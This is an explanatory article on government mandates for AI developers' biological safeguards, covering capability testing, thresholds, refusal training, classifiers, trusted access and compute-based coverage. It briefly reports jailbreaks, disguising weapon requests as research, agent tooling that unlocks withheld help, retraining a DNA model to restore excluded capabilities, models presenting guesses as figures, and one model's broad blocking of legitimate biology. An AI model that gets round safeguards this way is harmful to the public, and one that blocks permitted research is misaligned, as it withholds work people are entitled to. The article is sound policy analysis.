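# Government mandates for AI developers' biological safeguards

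## Biological weapons risk from AI and the laws that address it

Several governments now regulate what AI developers do to stop their models from helping someone make a biological weapon. Before any law required it, the largest companies had begun publishing plans for handling severe risks, training their models to refuse certain requests, and restricting who could use the models for sensitive biology. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since put parts of this practice into law. The United States federal government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation with the companies.

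Biological access controls are measures developers use to limit harmful biological help from their models. They include refusals, filters on questions and answers, account checks, trusted access (special access for vetted users), and protection of the model against theft.

### How a model could help, and what uplift means

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a research review, traces the path to a weapon from gathering information and designing an agent, through procurement, synthesis and testing, to scale-up and release. General-purpose models are most useful near the start of that path, where they can find and combine scattered scientific literature, help plan experiments, write code for analysis and suggest why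 an experiment failed. They help legitimate biologists with the same tasks, which is a large part of the difficulty in preventing misuse.

Biological design tools are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, and can propose new sequences. AI agents, which are models that break a goal into steps and operate other programs, may enable people to use design tools they could not have used alone.

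Producing a pathogen still requires someone to turn a digital design into physical DNA and then do the laboratory work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, while physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They also cite a dissenting analysis which holds that other researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier.

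Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook gives very little uplift to a person who owns the textbook. Uplift also varies with the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. A state weapons programme may gain little in relative terms because it already has experts, but with its resources even a modest gain could matter more. A single uplift figure for a model therefore means little without a statement of who used the model and what skills and tools they already had.

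Experts disagree about how worried to be, but less than it first appears. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making capabilities once limited to state programmes increasingly available to new actors. Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on the subject from the research organisation RAND, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". These views can both be right, because the Harvard warning concerns how the risk is changing and Guerra's remark concerns its present level.

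### Why a few developers are a point of control

Most of the leading models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so users send requests over the internet and never hold the model themselves. The developer can refuse a request, filter requests or answers, ask who the user is, or close the account. It can also withhold a whole class of capabilities from all of its public users at once. In August 2026, Owens reported, Anthropic acknowledged that protein design and other research biology capabilities were not available for general access in its most capable model.

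Brookings estimated in *What is California's AI safety law?* that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A government can supervise these few companies much more easily than the millions of people who use their models.

The control lasts only as long as the developer keeps the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's outputs, to itself. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train it further. Chan and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a biological design tool trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later trained the model on data of that kind and gave it a modest ability in the area the developers had tried to exclude. Many specialised tools are already openly available. In one survey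 that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Rules for companies that host large general-purpose models do not cover those tools, so the developer's control over access is less valuable than it would be if hosted models were the only route to dangerous capabilities.

### The terms in the laws

The laws group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the term CBRN. The three state laws use this term in their definitions of "catastrophic risk", which are nearly word for word the same in AGORA's archive copy of the Californian act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk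 that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

All three definitions exclude information that a person could find publicly, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This exclusion roughly reflects the idea of uplift, which is that only what the model adds should count. However, a model may help by collecting many public facts, putting them in order and explaining them to someone who would not have understood the originals. The wording does not make clear whether the exclusion covers that kind of help.

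European law uses a broader concept, "systemic risk". *Article 55* of the EU AI Act concerns risks that arise from the most capable general-purpose models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, among other things. A companion document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code), sets out the details. According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025), developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

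The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. They place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", the developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's nearest equivalent is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category presumed to apply when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold.

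A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks. It is called a frontier AI framework in the state laws and a Safety and Security Framework in the EU Code. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add stronger safeguards. A biological threshold might be the point at which a model could substantially help a person with only basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model and applies the stronger safeguards if the model has reached the threshold. The protection this provides depends on where the developer sets the threshold and how honestly and thoroughly it tests.

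### Laws, codes, orders and promises

Safety frameworks began as promises that bound only the company making them, and the company could rewrite them. The state laws require a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that violates its own framework also violates the law.

The EU AI Act and the three state acts bind every developer within their scope. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models must meet the AI Act's duties, and the Code describes one way to do so. According to CSET, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Under the Act's *Article 55*, developers that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, but it remained subject to the Act. The EU's rules are often mistakenly called "voluntary"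 because the Code is.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can affect what companies do by changing how agencies use their existing powers, but it is easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that on 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the previous administration's main AI order, issued in October 2023. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the current order, Executive Order 14409. The order tells agencies to test models for advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. It does not mention biology, and it expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing.

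Three American states enacted AI safety laws within a year. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version three months later (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended version closely follows California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two. In Europe, the duties began a year before the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could enforce them for new models, and two years before it could do so for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

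| Instrument | Adopted | In force | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Published 12 July 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties for the most capable models from 2 August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 (new models) and August 2027 (existing models) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; supports duties that apply from 2 August 2025 | Follow a set process for assessing and reducing CBRN and other systemic risks |
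| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |
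| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | On signature, with agency deadlines of 30 and 60 days | Agencies to test cyber capabilities and offer developers a voluntary framework |

California's is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026, so any evidence about the effects of the other two concerns preparation for them.

### Codifying practice or strengthening it

These mandates may only turn existing industry practice into a legal duty, without raising its level. California's legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, and New York's legislature repeated the finding almost verbatim. Brookings judged that much of the Californian law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". Both legislatures also found, however, that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.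 By contrast, CSET described the European Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing in mid-2025.

These judgements concern different texts and use different standards. A law that requires only what a careful company already does can still change what happens if that company becomes less careful. A mandate can strengthen biological access controls in five distinct ways, and it may succeed in one but fail in the others.

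1. It may set a higher minimum, by demanding more testing or stronger safeguards than developers had adopted on their own. The comparison has to be with what companies were doing before the law, which is often harder to establish than what the law requires.
2. Safeguards may become harder to withdraw. A company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary control overnight; a law can forbid this, or at least oblige the company to explain itself in public.
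3. The law may reach developers who had no safeguards. A rule that costs the leading companies nothing can be demanding for a laggard, provided that the laggard falls within its scope.
4. Outsiders may gain the ability to check. Without a mandate the public depends largely on each developer's account of its own tests, whereas a law can give a regulator or an independent auditor access to the evidence.
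5. Failure may carry consequences, such as a fine or an order to change or withdraw a model. How much these add depends on which failures trigger them, and on whether the penalty is large enough for a company of that size to notice.

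## How developers control access to biological help

Developers begin controlling access to biological help before release, when they test what a new model can do. The results guide their choice of safeguards. Some safeguards take effect during training, and others when a user sends a request or after the conversation ends. Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic released the current versions, both numbered 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

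### Testing a new model

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score poorly on a test made up of them, and that score will reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version without that training. Anthropic used such a version for most of its human-run biological tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the models' tests and safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

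Developers compare a model's scores on automated tests with levels they have chosen in advance. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, which concerned the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model met all the criteria for one target in ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in practice.

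The rest of the evidence comes from expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model and then rate it. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's way of working can change the result a lot.

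Anthropic also ran an exercise with a defensive aim. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that a model can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a biologist lacks, at least when the biologist has a doctorate and the task is only to write a plan.

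The red teamers also found serious weaknesses. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the mistakes, while others carried them forward. A test that measures only the model's best answers will therefore overstate how much it helps a novice.

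### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

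The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy research, and measuring RNA. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was completion of the three middle tasks.

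Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five people without models (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

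The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. With so few finishing, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but a very large benefit is unlikely for those models and users.

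The participants' records help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and named the wrong materials when asked to help assemble DNA. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, confidence in the models fell among the people using them and rose among those without access.

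The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they split the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to complete the whole process.

The age of Hong and colleagues' study limits what it can show about current models. Most participants' work relied on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are more than a year older than Fable 5.2. Users have also had another year to learn how to get good answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

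Studies of work done on a computer have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without them. The study's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was closer to three and a half times as high. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups scored about the same.

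Later company tests point to steady improvement. *Section 2*, a published summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the virology protocols participants wrote with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes extracts from the Mythos 5.2 system card about an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. In that exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because these exercises produced only written plans, they cannot settle whether novices still face the barrier that Hong and colleagues' novices met in the laboratory.

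### Deciding that a model has reached a threshold

The developer must then use these scores and expert opinions to decide which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

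The evidence rarely settles whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and it treats its recent models as though they have. It has reasoned this way since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model said the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Google DeepMind reported the next month that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for CBRN risk. All three companies added safeguards without firm evidence that their models could help a novice all the way to producing a weapon.

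CB-2 is now the harder threshold to judge. Anthropic (2026) found the decision much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, but concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that take expertise to spot. The company still restricted access to research biology in both models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* highlights such cases, in which a company adds protections before a model has clearly crossed any threshold, and proposes published warning levels between the existing thresholds. Without them, outsiders have no way to predict when a company will add the extra protections, or to object if it removes them.

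Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers likewise accepted the conclusion about the previous version but criticised the evidence, which depended heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They estimated that human participants in one automated comparison had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had arranged outside review for some other risks.

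A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. Such a change may be an improvement, since a definition written for weaker models can turn out to be vague or poorly targeted. However, "below the threshold" may then mean something different from one year's documents to the next.

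Other leading developers have defined their thresholds differently. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set a "High" threshold at meaningful help that enables someone with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat, and a "Critical" threshold that includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. It measured this help against the tools available in 2021, so the comparison excludes rival AI models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind based its threshold on whether a model helps people with low or medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

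Meta and xAI took less similar approaches. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that uniquely made such an attack possible. In August 2025, xAI set a target for its safeguards instead of for capability. Its deployed models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. An extremely capable model could meet that target if its refusals and filters worked. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions show differences of approach more reliably than the exact limits each company applies in December 2026.

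### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training takes place before release. Developers show the model many requests with better and worse responses, and adjust its weights to make the better responses more likely. The better response is to decline when answering would help someone make a weapon, but to answer a question about how vaccines work. This training builds the tendency to respond this way into the model itself, so it works without a separate program.

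A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can fail because the model has only the text it is given, and a person with harmful aims may describe the work as ordinary research. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Refusals therefore do not automatically improve with each release, even at a company that tests for them.

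A model also behaves differently once developers connect it to other software. Chan and colleagues describe research in which programs that let a model plan and use scientific tools made possible some assistance that the model alone would have withheld. A developer that tests refusals only in a chat window may therefore overestimate how well they work in an agent.

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's restrictions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests, because an attacker would need many answers to make a weapon and a single lapse provides only one. Anthropic said in its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections that its safeguards against misuse focus on universal jailbreaks.

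### Filters on requests and answers

Filters act as a second line of defence that does not depend on the main model's own behaviour. The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that checks both what a user asks and what the model produces. If it detects a restricted biology task or harmful output, the system sends the request to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user still gets a reply, but from a model that can give a malicious user less help.

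Anthropic builds its classifier from written rules about what to restrict and allow. Staff use the rules to prepare training examples, train the classifier on them, and then check that it still catches harmful material. In 2025, OpenAI described a two-stage system for ChatGPT agent, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower model judged whether the answer was permissible. The second stage costs more to run, so it makes sense to reserve it for the small share of conversations that the first flags.

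A classifier can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and adjusting it to reduce one error tends to increase the other. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifier to block some requests that are very likely harmless. Making the same classifier stricter widens this margin, but a better classifier can narrow it without letting more dangerous material through.

Filters can also fail because nobody switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that many contractor conversations went without the biological filters for eleven months. Even a perfectly accurate filter can't catch anything in conversations it isn't applied to, so measurements of a classifier's performance need to be accompanied by a measurement of how much traffic reaches it.

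Developers try to find the remaining gaps in their safeguards before attackers do. Anthropic pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that the program had found one so far, which Anthropic fixed after paying the finder $25,000. The company also prepares to close newly discovered gaps quickly. These arrangements depend on someone reporting the problem or on staff noticing it in use.

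### What wrongly blocked requests cost biologists

Some legitimate biology resembles weapons work, so a filter may flag it. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A rule strict enough to catch every attempt to disguise weapons work would also block much of this research.

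When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block almost all biology queries, although it expected this to frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Users could get help from the new model immediately on subjects such as programming and law, but an older model often answered questions about their blood tests.

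On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks and is relative to a launch setting that blocked nearly everything, so it does not give the proportion of legitimate requests that the filter still stops. Most of the improvement went to patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still fell back for virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic acknowledged left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

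On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Because the test covers science broadly, the small average difference can hide a large effect on the few people who work entirely within the restricted area, such as a virologist who loses access to the best model for every task.

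Neither figure measures delayed experiments or abandoned projects, which would matter most in deciding whether the blocking does more good than harm. The benefit is just as hard to measure because it consists of attacks that did not happen.

### Watching accounts and closing them

Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. One account's questions about laboratory technique may each be harmless but form a worrying pattern over a month. Developers therefore store conversations for a time and run automated checks on them, and staff investigate flagged accounts. Staff may then warn the user, close the account or report it to the authorities. In May 2025, Time reported that Anthropic already removed users who persistently tried to jailbreak Claude.

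Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes seven kinds of harmful activity, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the cases across all seven areas involved its less capable models rather than the Fable or Mythos class. The stronger safeguards on the newer models may have deterred misuse, but the pattern may equally reflect how recently those models became available or the limits of what the company could detect.

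Monitoring usually detects misuse after the model has responded, so the user may already have the answer. A banned user can still turn to another developer or to a model that anyone can download. Monitoring also requires records, and many business customers want a supplier that keeps none. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for Mythos models. It is developing a system that would run the safety checks on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic could monitor them without retaining any data itself.

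### Trusted access for vetted scientists

Trusted access is meant to reduce the downsides of blocking by taking into account the person as well as the request. A scientist or institution applies, and the developer reviews who they are and what they want to do. Approved users get looser filters, a more capable model or both. A vaccine laboratory can then get a full answer to a question about a virus, while an anonymous account asking the same question gets a fallback response.

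Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the company kept biology and chemistry researchers on its less capable Opus models while it was setting up access to Mythos-class models with the US government. By the launch of version 5.2, Anthropic had expanded the programme, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos. OpenAI announced a similar scheme with GPT-5 in August 2025 that let vetted life-science customers use a less restricted version of the model.

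Vetting that demands too much excludes small laboratories, independent researchers and scientists in countries whose institutions the developer cannot easily check, while vetting that demands too little lets anyone with a convincing application get around the filters. Users whom the developer was right to approve may also misuse their access. Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a distinct risk because people with genuine credentials have already passed the checks on which the other safeguards rely. Continuing to monitor approved users partly addresses this problem and is one reason for the retention rule on Mythos.

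Trusted access also lets a developer reasonably block more requests from everyone else. Without it, a company must choose between serving vaccine researchers and restricting dangerous requests from strangers. If the scheme is fast and fair, the company can keep strict public filters while hindering research much less. The time it takes to approve a legitimate laboratory is therefore a useful measure of the scheme's quality, along with the number of bad applicants it rejects.

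### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or vetting. The stolen copy keeps its refusal training, but further training can weaken or remove it.

Developers begin by working out who might attack and how. Anthropic's ASL-3 plan of May 2025 covered likely attackers, the assets that need protection and the routes an attacker might take. Common measures include limiting which employees can reach the model's weights, requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, and restricting how much data can leave the computers that store the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them over a connection with limited bandwidth is slow, which gives security staff time to notice.

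These measures can fail through a software flaw, a stolen password or a dishonest employee. A state intelligence service is harder to defend against than a criminal group because it has more money and can put pressure on staff. A developer's claim to protect its weights therefore means little unless the developer specifies which of these attackers it expects to stop.

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama, which let researchers study and adapt the models freely. For such a model, nearly all the protection has to come from testing before release, what the developer leaves out of the training data, and the decision whether to publish at all. A company that discovers a problem afterwards can release a safer version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

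## Which developers and models the mandates cover

The EU and the three states decide which models to regulate mainly by how much computing went into training them, and the states also consider the developer's revenue. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, but it can find out how much a model helps with biology only by testing it after training. Neither computing nor revenue measures biological ability, and some models relevant to biological weapons fall outside all of these laws.

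### The EU's limit and the power to designate

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

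The Act lists the criteria for designation in an annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex XIII*. The criteria begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computing. They also include the type of inputs and outputs, with biological sequences as an example. The drafters evidently had biological models in mind, but the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, depending on how wide a range of tasks the model can perform.

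Another criterion is reach, meaning how widely people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure it. The study considers risks such as bias, which grow as more people rely on a model. Reach is a poor guide to biological risk because one capable user may be enough to cause harm.

The 10^25 limit dates from 2023 and has been disputed for much of the time since. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies. Leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note prioritized reviewing the limit in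 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, observers expected tens of models to exceed the limit within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The text in force in July still had 10^25. A higher limit would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but it would also exempt some that are as capable as those the limit originally targeted.

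### The states' limits

None of the state laws lets an agency add a model below their limit of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts computing from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Later training can therefore put a model over the limit, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Computing used to answer questions does not count, although models can often give better answers by reasoning for longer.

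The revenue limit is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of companies under common control with the developer. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It need not publish a safety framework or summarise its risk tests, and the main civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. Because the limit uses the previous year's revenue, a new company could spend its investors' money on a model above 10^26 operations and release it before the heavier duties apply. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue limit.

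The three states' definitions are materially identical, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so if one state covers a developer, the other two almost certainly will too if it operates there. From 2027 a New York office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it. Until then, outsiders have to infer which developers are covered from estimates of their revenue and computing.

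### Applying the limits to particular models

The usual estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a small unit of data, such as a short word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

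Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. The EU would presume that this model has systemic risk, but the state laws would not cover it, even if its developer earned billions. To cross the state limit, the developer would have to use more than three times the original amount of computing on later training, or start with about 417 billion active parameters and the same data.

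Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, works the same way, except that each token is a single letter of DNA. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU limit and about one forty-fifth of the states' limit.

The table also includes DeepSeek-V3 (a language model from China, released in December 2024) and a hypothetical small model trained on a larger model's answers.

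| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 100 billion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Hypothetical small model | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | No | No |

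These are estimates of the main training run. Their errors could matter for a model close to a limit, but none of the four is that close.

### Biological design models

The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, would have covered Evo 2. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 was trained with more than twenty times the latter amount. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has adopted a separate threshold for biological models.

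Training a biological design model with more computing power would not necessarily bring it under the current laws. The state acts cover only models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that reads and writes DNA may not meet that definition, however large it is, and for similar reasons it would not normally count as general-purpose in the EU. A legislature that wanted to cover biological design models would therefore have to change the definition as well as the computing threshold.

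The laws do cover some indirect uses. When a covered general-purpose model operates a design tool for a user, the resulting harm can count as a catastrophic risk under the state definitions if the model materially contributed to it. A large developer therefore has reason to test what its model can do with such tools. This matters most for users who could not run the tools themselves, since a trained biologist can download one and use it directly without involving a covered company.

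### Capable models that need less computing

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, listed DeepSeek's R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3 and used little extra training compared with the original run, so R1 was well below both limits, and California's later law would not have covered it.

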